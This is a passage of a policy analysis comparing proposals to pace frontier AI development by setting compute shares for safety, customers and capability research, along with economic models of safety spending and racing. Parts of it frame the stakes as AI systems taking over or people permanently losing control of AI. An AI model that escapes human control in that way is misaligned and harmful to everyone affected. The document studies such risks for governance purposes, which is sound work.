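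It is unclear how much safer the world would become in those months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that fixing compute shares fixes when new capabilities arrive, while the risk varies with how productive safety research turns out to be. Nobody has measured that productivity. Ten months with five times the usual share of compute could help a great deal if safety researchers make fast progress, but would mostly postpone the danger if they are stuck.

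### Whether the government could impose them

The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could make companies pace frontier development "with essentially no further preparation". It acknowledged that Congress might need to approve some of its proposals, as well as an agency with the power to compel audits.

One reader of its blog replied that no existing law allows the government to require compute shares. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress has given them, and no statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. The two most likely candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act does not authorize peacetime tariffs, which suggests that judges would be suspicious of another new use. Congress designed the Defense Production Act to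 increase factory output in wartime. Compute floors would redirect data centres rather than shut them down, which is arguably closer to that purpose, but the reader pointed out that nobody had ever used these statutes to control the pace of a technology's development.

The same reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, including one or two years for an agency to write it. By then companies might have had an Automated Coder for several years. The estimate may be too long, since Congress has acted faster after disasters. It passed a major accounting law about eight months after the Enron scandal and, as another reader noted, emergency bills within days of the September 2001 attacks. But compute floors are meant to be in place before a disaster.

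The executive branch has acted against AI companies much faster. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* describes how the White House shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Friday evening in June 2026. It did so by imposing export controls, because it believed that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Both models were still unavailable a week later. The shutdown shows that a government can stop a product without waiting for a new law. It is weaker evidence that the government could set compute shares, because checking that a company meets a minimum share requires lasting access to its records, whereas anybody can see whether a model is on sale.

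Congress became more favourable in November, when Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. But President Trump opposes pacing and binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to win without weakening the rules.

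The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that summer, takes another approach. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes its core as public safety frameworks and reports on models, internal use and incidents, plus an emergency power to shut systems down. It would also permanently bar states from enforcing their own rules in this area. That might rule out one of the AI Futures Project's alternatives, since the group thought state governments could enforce some of its proposals if the federal government did not.

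Other people who take the risks seriously want something milder. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would wait until automated AI research passed a danger threshold and then give companies incentives to move resources toward safety or wider use of existing AI. They focus mainly on preparation because they are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, particularly if the government regulates badly. ptd (2026), in the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, calls for a smaller demand because companies might accept it.

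The AI Futures Project partly answers the fear of bad regulation. It argues that a percentage that applies to every frontier company gives officials less room to punish one they dislike than a judgment about each company's risk would, and that bribery is easier to catch when a rule is clear. This argument holds for the percentages but is weaker for the exceptions, since a hostile auditor could refuse one company's requests to withhold code and grant its rival's.

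### Competition with China

A law that binds only American companies leaves Chinese ones free to catch up. One reader wrote that it "virtually hands the keys to the kingdom to China". The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether. This is because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, so slower American development would give them less to copy.

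The group adds that China might follow the American example, and that the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. It also thinks the lead might even grow if companies used the time to protect their models, since at present China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it. The essay *America First* questions whether China is likely to overtake the United States at all, arguing that only one country can currently produce a frontier model.

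Gan treats the one-year estimate as a deadline, so that no capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. By the rough formula above, the example floors would delay capabilities by 10 months with the expected spillovers, which meets the deadline, and by 15 months without them, which misses it. The better the publication rule works, the sooner the government might feel pressure to loosen the floors. But the deadline is cautious, because the one-year estimate is for a complete halt and American companies would still be advancing under the floors.

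Publishing American safety research carries a risk, because Chinese developers could also learn whatever it reveals about building more capable models. The group would require openness only for the safety share, which limits this risk but does not eliminate it.

### Who would check the shares

The floors need auditors that a company cannot dismiss. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the only example of employee-level access so far, METR's at Anthropic, was voluntary, and that a company could withdraw such access as soon as an audit threatened to delay its training. Another reader compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry and can arrive unannounced. Anthropic plans to give its embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, but this commitment is also voluntary.

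Publication would make only part of the auditors' work easier. They could read what a company had published from its safety share, but they would still have to confirm that the customer share served customers and that capability research used no more than its 5 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes two ways to cheat on almost any pacing rule. A company can persuade auditors to accept a false account of the chips they can see, or it can do forbidden work on chips they do not know about. Publishing safety research would prevent neither, since a company could release excellent papers based on work done on its declared chips while training a new model on undeclared ones.

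Lifland therefore wants companies to report regularly how they use all their compute, and outside auditors to verify the reported uses and check for hidden chips. Companies would sort their research into capability and safety work in these reports, a distinction the August proposal tried to avoid. Dean and Larsen's November plan also relies on this distinction, although they concede that capability research is hard to define precisely.

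## The November 2026 proposals for a research ceiling and rising safety shares

In August the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety. On 17 November Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group, instead proposed a maximum share for capability research, with no minimum for safety. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and may use the rest for anything that does not make its models more capable.

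| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research inside the company | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total under the ceiling** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The cut frees 46 points. Customers get 32 of them, and the filters and the non-capability research get 7 each. All three become about 2.7 times as large, so the example does not favour safety over customers.

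The split is also only an example. A ceiling ensures that companies do less capability research but doesn't require them to do more safety research, so a company could give all 46 points to customers, leave its safety research at 4 percent and still comply.

A ceiling on capability research would, however, reduce what the company gives up by doing safety research. Suppose a unit of compute is worth $3 million to a lab in capability research, $2.2 million in a safety project and $2 million serving customers. Without a ceiling, the lab chooses capability research. Once capability research reaches the ceiling, the lab chooses the safety project over serving customers. Gan's reading of Anthropic's filing suggests that the company values research compute above the revenue it gives up, so a ceiling could have this effect. But the lab would still choose serving customers over a safety project worth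 only $1 million, and the case for a fixed share rests on projects like that.

### What counts as capability research

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability, even if it also makes models safer. This covers running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and training more capable models. It also covers internal inference that supports this work, such as running a coding agent to write a capability researcher's experiments. If the company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute used to serve those customers counts too.

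The same day, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offered a more detailed definition. They wanted a limit on the defined activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjusted or redescribed their work to escape it, and they wanted reasonable experts to agree on how the definition applies in most cases. They point out that the simplest definition that meets these demands counts everything an AI company does as capability work.

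Westover and Sheffield exempt some activities so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety. They also want outsiders to keep using the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both if exempt activities prove too hard to distinguish from restricted ones.

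The proposals err on the side of counting harmless projects as capability work. Misclassifying a safety experiment uses up some of a company's room under its ceiling, but missing a large capability project defeats the purpose of the ceiling. The proposals largely ignore work that uses little compute, since it hardly changes the total.

### Why a company need not prove that work is safety work

Under a safety floor, a company has to show that enough of its work makes AI safer, whereas under a ceiling it only has to show that the work not counted toward the ceiling does little to make its models more capable. Serving customers meets that test and doesn't have to be classified as safety work. A useless safety project also meets it, because the project wastes money but does not speed up capability research.

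The lab in the earlier example has 100 units of compute and uses 5 for plain safety work, 10 for mixed work that serves both safety and capability, and 35 for pure capability work. Under a floor, it could relabel the mixed work as safety. Dean and Larsen's rule counts the mixed work as capability research whatever the lab calls it, so the capability total is 45 units. To report a lower total without changing its research, the lab would have to argue that the mixed work did not advance capability.

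This strictness could harm some useful safety research. To get under a ceiling of 20 percent, the lab has to cut 25 of those 45 units, and it will probably keep the work that earns the most. Research that makes models both safer and more useful has to compete with pure capability research for the remaining 20 units. A floor encourages this mixed work, because it is the most profitable way to meet the requirement. A ceiling therefore favors safety research with no commercial by-product more than a floor does.

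To check the work outside the ceiling, Dean and Larsen suggest that each company disclose its compute use every two weeks and describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If the draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of the non-capability compute has a 96 percent chance of appearing in any one disclosure, and a project that uses a hundredth has a 26 percent chance. The disclosures would therefore reveal large misclassified projects quickly if the descriptions were honest. Dean and Larsen claim that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies faced strong pressure to misreport.

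### How much a ceiling would achieve

Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year's delay is for a stricter ceiling of 15 percent. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the year to prepare something more durable, such as the international agreement in Plan A. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

A percentage ceiling allows more research each year as a company's total compute grows. If the total quadruples annually, as Anthropic's spending recently did, 20 percent of it reaches the original 66 units after about ten months. At the leading supercomputers' growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, this takes about 16 months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute constant.

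Before the November plan, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, recommended a hard cap on the compute that companies use for internal research. It rejected taxes on AI output, bans on data centres and six-month pauses in training as standalone solutions because each had significant downsides. A cap on research compute lets customers keep their service and can even increase it.

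Evan Hubinger, whose idea lay behind the publication rule in the August proposal, would rather restrict which models a company may use internally. Lifland and Dean replied under their LessWrong usernames in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They consider rules under which a company may do AI research only with models that are, for example, six months old. They judge ceilings to be about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A ceiling slows research immediately, whereas a delay has more lasting benefits. They think the choice is close enough that supporters should back whichever is clearly more feasible.

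ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* assesses what such limits would do to the American lead. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would erase part of that lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than one might expect. This estimate supports the AI Futures Project's view that the United States could act alone, although both depend on how much Chinese developers gain from American models.

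### Twenty-five percent by 205 points

On 19 November, a LessWrong user called ptd proposed that AI companies commit to using 25 percent of their compute for safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a larger share as scores rise further. The proposal has had little uptake, and the post received a score of 4 and one comment. But ptd tries to derive both the share and the point at which it applies, which the 2023 call for one third did not.

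The 25 percent share is the midpoint of a range taken from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, even on low estimates.

ptd derives the score by comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion. ptd picks the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as the most damaging AI attack so far, with damage of roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, with 169 points. ptd then assumes that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every 5 points, because a 5-point rise used to correspond to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests.

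The increase from 169 to 205 is 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which is a factor of about 147 (2^7.2). An attack 147 times as damaging as the Binance theft would cost between $440 billion and $880 billion, a range that includes the cost of Chernobyl. On these assumptions, AI at 205 points could do as much damage as the worst nuclear accident, and developers should spend on safety as nuclear plants do.

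The Binance theft is doubtful evidence of what AI could do at 169 points. *The CIA, FBI and Binance hacks, and KXCO's open-source post-quantum packages* (Heffernan, 2026), an article that promotes security software, reports that the FBI attributed the theft of more than $6 billion to North Korea. Binance says the attacker got the exchange's internal signing service to sign on the attacker's behalf. North Korean hackers may have used AI, but the release of a strong model before the theft does not show that AI caused the loss.

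The assumption about doubling is weaker still. A model that can complete tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much damage. It might do no more until it can finish an entire attack, and then do far more. ptd acknowledges that the assumption is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". If L is the damage AI could do at 169 points, in billions of dollars, and d is the number of points per doubling, AI reaches Chernobyl's level of damage at

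E = 169 + d × log₂(700/L).

| Assumptions | Score at which damage reaches $700 billion |
|---|---|
| ptd's: L is 3 to 6, d is 5 | 203 to 208 |
| AI caused only a tenth of the Binance loss | 220 to 225 |
| Danger doubles every 3 points | 190 to 193 |
| Danger doubles every 10 points | 238 to 248 |

The result depends little on the size of the theft, since halving L adds only 5 points. But the right value of d is very uncertain, and plausible values move the threshold by dozens of points.

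Even a reliable threshold would not justify 25 percent. The safety share of a nuclear plant's cost depends on the price of cooling systems, containment and other protections. If engineers found a cheaper way to cool a reactor, the share would fall but the plant would be just as safe. Most of the money also pays for protecting one plant with known methods, which is closer to running misuse filters than to research on unsolved problems. AI developers might need much more or much less than 25 percent for that research.

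The threshold may also come too late. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI outperforms top human experts at about 210 points. If scores rise by 15 points a year, AI would reach that level four months after passing 205. ptd admits that 25 percent at such a late stage looks like "a bad joke" compared with plans that limit research to less than 20 percent of compute, but argues that companies might agree to the smaller demand and that it would set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause.

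### A trigger without a percentage

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wrote its report in response to the July letter from AI company employees. Its plan begins with an analysis of which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If research passes a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources out of the risky activities. The plan does not set a fixed share or score.

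IFP's plan covers talent as well as compute. Companies could move these resources toward wider use of existing AI, by serving more customers or building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They could also move them into research that would make further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defences against them. A company could satisfy the plan by moving everything to new applications, so the plan, like Dean and Larsen's ceiling, does not guarantee more safety research.

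The plan is much more permissive than a ceiling. It affects only the activities that analysts judge dangerous, and only after they become dangerous. IFP writes that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP mainly wants to avoid jumps in capability that come too often for anyone to prepare. Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and in IFP's worst scenarios, jumps of that size happen every week or every day.

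IFP's report, by Fist and colleagues, leaves open which activities to slow, where the resources should go, whether the government should influence that choice, and how long officials would have to decide. This makes the plan hard to compare with a numerical rule. The omission is partly deliberate, since Fist and colleagues first want preparations that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless, such as technology for verifying how companies use their chips.

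### What a trigger adds to a share

People who disagree about the future can still agree on a rule that has a trigger. Someone who thinks 205 points is decades away gives up little by accepting ptd's proposal, and someone who expects it soon gets the protection they want. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will allow such compromises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) makes the same argument for promises about safeguards.

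A score-based trigger also adjusts to the speed of progress. If scores rise by 15 points a year, closing the 36-point gap between Astra's score and 205 would take about two and a half years. If automated research doubles that rate, it would take a little over one year. A rule with a fixed date of 2029 would suit the slower case but come much too late in the faster one.

But a trigger needs a measure that people trust, and they may not agree on one. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest its Mythos models started a faster trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. A rule triggered by faster progress would therefore have taken effect under Anthropic's benchmarks but not under Epoch AI's tests. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed another measure in November, the perplexity of its models in pretraining, which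 is how badly they predict text. Perplexity tracks this first stage of training closely but would miss abilities that a model gains later.

The rule also has to specify whose model triggers it. Lifland observes that conditional pacing could apply to one company and not another, or to a company one week and not the next. If the trigger is each company's own score, the leader has to move compute to safety while its rivals catch up. Using the best score in the industry would instead make companies with weaker models move compute to safety because of risks they did not create.

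A sudden jump in the required share would be difficult too. A lab that went from 5 to 25 percent on the day it reached 205 points would need five times as much safety work ready to run. ptd's wording asks for 25 percent *by* 205 points, so companies could increase the share gradually. Starting from 5 percent at 169 points, a straight line would be

safety share = 5 + (20/36) × (score − 169) percent,

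which gives 15 percent at 187 points and 25 percent at 205. On such a schedule, an error of a few points in the score changes the required share by only two or three percentage points, whereas with a single threshold it could decide whether the rule applies at all.

The condition may also be met just when a company least wants to keep its promise, because its models have become very valuable and its rivals are close behind. Anthropic had promised to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Promising a percentage would not have removed that pressure, but a share that rises gradually at least lets outsiders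 see early on whether a company is keeping to the schedule.

Any of these triggers would require auditors to verify both what the models can do and how companies allocate their chips. Lifland's case for verified records of compute also applies to rules that only require safeguards, because a company could otherwise switch the safeguards off on unmonitored chips. Companies would have to start keeping those records well before a model reached the threshold.

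## Economic models of how large the share should be and who should pay

Most of the proposed percentages are informed guesses. Bengio and colleagues did not show how they arrived at one third, and ptd borrowed 25 percent from nuclear power. A few economists have instead built models that derive the right amount of safety spending from explicit assumptions about risk, competition and what people give up.

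Gan also used the model that gave the rough delays for the August floors to examine where extra compute for safety research should come from. The model covers one lab's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed.

### How Gan's model works

The lab's shares again satisfy x + s + i = 1, and start at 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. A regulator chooses the shares to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. The regulator may take only a set amount of service from customers and must meet the 12-month deadline for every capability.

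Capability advances at

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε,

where K is the lab's total compute, so x × K is the compute that capability research gets. The factor φ is the productivity of research with the lab's current best model. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The exponent ε, called the elasticity, is how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half.

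Suppose the lab cuts capability research from 50 to 30 percent of its compute and moves those 20 percentage points to safety. Capability research then has 40 percent less compute, but at a given capability and date it slows by only about 23 percent, because its speed varies with the square root of its compute (√(30/50) ≈ 0.77). The lab ends the period about three months behind, or more than five months behind if its total compute did not grow.

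Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

danger = (risk of running models at this level + risk of the next step up × pace) × e^(−S).

The risk of running a model accumulates every month, because the model has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions or be misused. Each step to a more capable model also carries a risk from training it, which is the same whether the step takes a week or a year. Slower research therefore means more months of exposure at each level of capability, but also more time to learn how to make the next level safe, with every 0.69 units of knowledge halving the danger.

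If the lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, it gains about 0.086 units a month, enough to halve the danger every eight months if its models stayed the same. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn much from watching its released models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share to one third would increase safety compute almost sevenfold but speed up learning by only about 80 percent.

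### Where the probabilities come from

In Gan's main result, well-timed safety spending that customers pay for cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent instead, the same spending cuts it to 14 percent. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

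The 75 percent is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and none of these probabilities is a forecast. The same example puts the risk at 40 percent if developers must present adequate safety cases. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the period, then works backward to find how productive safety research would have to be for a pause to reduce the risk that much. The model's figure for the productivity of safety research therefore depends on two guesses about risk and on the assumption that a 12-month pause would reduce risk as much as requiring safety cases would.

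Gan scales the benefit of the pause so that it removes the same proportion of the total danger in the 25 percent and 75 percent cases, and the safety spending then removes about half of the total in each. The 25 percent case therefore does not independently support the 75 percent case. If the probability starts at 5 percent, the spending lowers it to 2.6 percent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 5 percent can therefore accept the model's comparisons between rules, but one who thinks safety research rarely works cannot.

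### Who should give up the compute

If customers provide the chips, they get less service during the 18 months, and every capability arrives on its original date. If capability research provides them, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. (The model contains no prices, so "paying" here means losing service, not money.)

Slowing capability research helps safety because it leaves more time to learn before each new level of capability. Gan's main comparison starts with a lab that already gives safety 14.8 percent of its compute. There, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than moving one from serving customers. Whether this is worth the delay depends on what happens to the research chips at the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs them for capability research.

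| Share of compute that customers can use afterwards | Danger removed per unit of lost service if customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use nearly all the freed chips at once, finishing on time is worth a lot to them, so they should provide the safety compute. If the chips suit only training, customers gain little from an early finish, so taking the compute from capability research sacrifices less value. The loss is the same from either source when customers can use 63.5 percent of the compute afterwards.

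The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If a lab puts more than 64 percent of its compute into capability research, extra safety compute should come from that research regardless of what customers can use later, because taking a percentage point from a large share slows capability progress less. Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. In 2025 the figure was at least 62 percent, just under the threshold, so the recommendation for Anthropic reversed within a year.

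Even the 2026 conclusion is uncertain, because the 73 percent includes spending on free users (perhaps 7 percent of the total) and on safety research (about 4 percent, if one week in July was typical). Subtracting both leaves about 62 percent, some of which is Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below the cut-off.

How the value of customer service rises with compute matters still more. Gan assumes that it rises with the square root of compute, adjusted for model quality. If it rises only with the fourth root, customers lose a great deal when their share shrinks, and the chips should come from capability research in every case. If it rises with the three-quarter power, the chips should come from customer service even when customers cannot use the freed chips. Gan calls this exponent a choice about how to value services, not an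 estimate. Some evidence comes from short-run studies of demand for language models, which find that sales rise only slightly more than in proportion when prices fall. That implies quickly diminishing returns and favours taking the chips from capability research, though customers may respond more over a longer period.

A bigger safety programme also shifts the burden to capability research. After customers' service has been cut by about 30 percent, it uses only 22 percent of the lab's compute. Further cuts would hurt customers more than a delay to capability research would, even if they could use all the freed chips later.

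The AI Futures Project's proposed floors would go further than any of these rules, because they would move compute from capability research to both safety and additional service for customers. In Gan's baseline, the first compute used for safety should instead come from compute that serves customers.

### Why the timing matters

A regulator can get more safety for the same loss of service by asking for it early. The bottom three rules in the table each reduce customers' service by 11.5 percent and leave capability research at 50 percent.

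| Safety share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger for more months than knowledge gained late. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted to safety early, because the lab has fewer chips then and its models are less useful. Under Gan's equations, the rule that changes the safety share once keeps it at 25.8 percent for about 12 of the 18 months. Over the whole period, this rule uses slightly less safety compute than the constant rule, about 14 percent of the total against 14.8, but leaves a lower risk, which an auditor who compared only the totals would miss.

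This result depends on how safety research uses compute. Gan assumes that progress depends on the share of compute that safety gets, so one percent of a small fleet produces as much progress as one percent of a large one. That may be right if safety researchers have to study the latest models, whose size grows with the fleet. If the absolute number of chips matters too, waiting for a larger fleet becomes more attractive. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, and that customers value a unit of service equally in every month. Early spending on safety is best only in comparison with using the compute to serve customers, and even that could reverse if safety research rapidly became more productive.

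Gan's best rules lower the required share over time, whereas the proposals by ptd and the AI Futures Project raise it. Both proposals could still be sensible before AI automates software engineering, the point at which Gan's model begins. A gradual start also gives a lab time to find useful safety projects, while Gan's model assumes a lab can multiply its safety research immediately. But if the share were still rising late in the period, much of the safety compute would come after the best time to use it.

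### Choosing a share before knowing how safety research works

Governments and companies would have to set a share without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan tests how much this ignorance worsens the outcome across 13 possible versions of safety research. In some it is more or less productive than in the baseline, in some its results stop working as models improve, and in others it also advances capability. The regulator must choose one constant set of shares for all 13. Gan then compares the outcome with that of the best constant shares it could have chosen with full knowledge.

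In the ten versions without spillover, committing early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. The increase is small because the regulator can take only a limited amount of service from customers, and the best division of compute for that amount is nearly the same whether or not safety research is productive. This comparison covers only constant shares, and a constant share still does nearly 7 percentage points worse than the best schedule in the table above.

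Spillover makes the loss from the commitment much larger, even though Gan assumes that safety compute advances capability only a fifth as much as the same compute in capability research. At the 11.5 percent limit on lost service, if customers can use the freed chips, the worst loss rises to 5.9 points. Faster capability progress accounts for little of this, since spillover alone raises the catastrophe probability under the chosen shares only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Most of the loss comes from requiring too little safety research. Because that research also brings better models sooner, customers lose less service than the regulator expected, and a regulator who had known this would have required more of it.

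A constant share may therefore work reasonably well for research with little effect on capability, such as work on proving that a model is not hiding its intentions. It works less well for research that advances both safety and capability, which developers have the most reason to count toward a quota.

The risk can be large even when the loss from ignorance is small. When safety research gets 14.5 percent of compute and capability research gets 50 percent, the outcome depends heavily on how productive safety research is.

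| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe at full speed | With 14.5% of compute in safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half the baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

### One third in Gan's model

The 2023 call by Bengio and colleagues concerned research budgets, so its closest equivalent in Gan's model is a third of the combined compute for capability and safety research. The constant rule in the timing table gives safety 14.8 of 64.8 units, or 23 percent. The rule with a single change starts with 25.8 of 75.8 units, or 34 percent, and later drops to 9 percent. This second rule nearly matches the call for the first year or so, but only by coincidence.

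To keep safety at one third of its research throughout without slowing capability research, a lab would need 25 units for safety, which would leave customers with 25 units instead of 45. Customers would lose about a quarter of their service, more than twice the 11.5 percent limit. If the lab took the units from capability research instead, it would cut capability research from 50 units to roughly 37 and raise safety from 5 to roughly 18. Customers would keep their 45 units, and the period would last just under two months longer.

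The model can support one third if the public will accept losses on that scale. It does not determine whether the public should accept them, because Gan chooses the limit on lost service as an input.

### Jones on how much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist known for his work on growth, tries to calculate the total. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he asked how much a similar willingness to pay would justify spending to reduce its risk.

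The method relies on the value governments put on preventing a death when they assess safety rules, about $10 million in the United States. The newsletter Platypus Economics illustrates this with airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save around 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, so airbags are a bargain. By the same reasoning, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

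Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. If m is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

m / (1 − m) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years. With a low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

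Jones's full model assumes that spending is more effective. It starts with a 1 percent risk and assumes that a sum equal to one year's national output would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

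| Changed assumption | Best spending, share of national output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

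The best share to spend can fall as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's output would remove four fifths of the removable risk, the best share is lower than in the baseline because society can remove most of that risk for less.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national output and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, making spending only about three times less effective reduces the best amount to zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

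Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. He wrote the paper before he moved, according to Platypus Economics.

Jones's percentages amount to far more money than a developer's safety share would. One percent of American output is roughly $290 billion a year, while a third of Anthropic's spending on compute for research and internal use, at its rate in the first half of 2026, is about $4 billion a year. The analysis is a strong argument that society as a whole may be spending too little, provided that useful ways to spend the money exist. It does little to settle whether a developer's share should be 10 percent or one third, since governments could fund much of the work. Some of the money might go to vaccines rather than AI research, because one of the dangers Jones considers is that someone uses AI to design a virus.

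Jones leaves open who should pay, but he notes that AI labs' decisions have huge effects on other people and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax would fall on both capability research and customers, and the public could decide how to spend the revenue, whereas under a quota the company decides.

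### Why competing firms choose speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how a developer reacts to its rivals, which neither Jones nor Gan does. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes the firm more likely to finish first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The model has no customers, so all the resources for extra safety come out of speed.

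When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger fraction goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. One reason is that each firm is less likely to win. Suppose, for simplicity, that firms are equally good and only the winner's safety work matters. With two firms, each has a one in two chance that its safety work will matter. With ten, the chance is one in ten, so each firm has less reason to pay for it.

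Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing," according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

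In the model, more resources always make firms faster, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each can also do more safety work, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Restricting compute could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, and only a handful of developers are currently at the frontier. The model does not establish whether the real industry is concentrated enough for this to happen.

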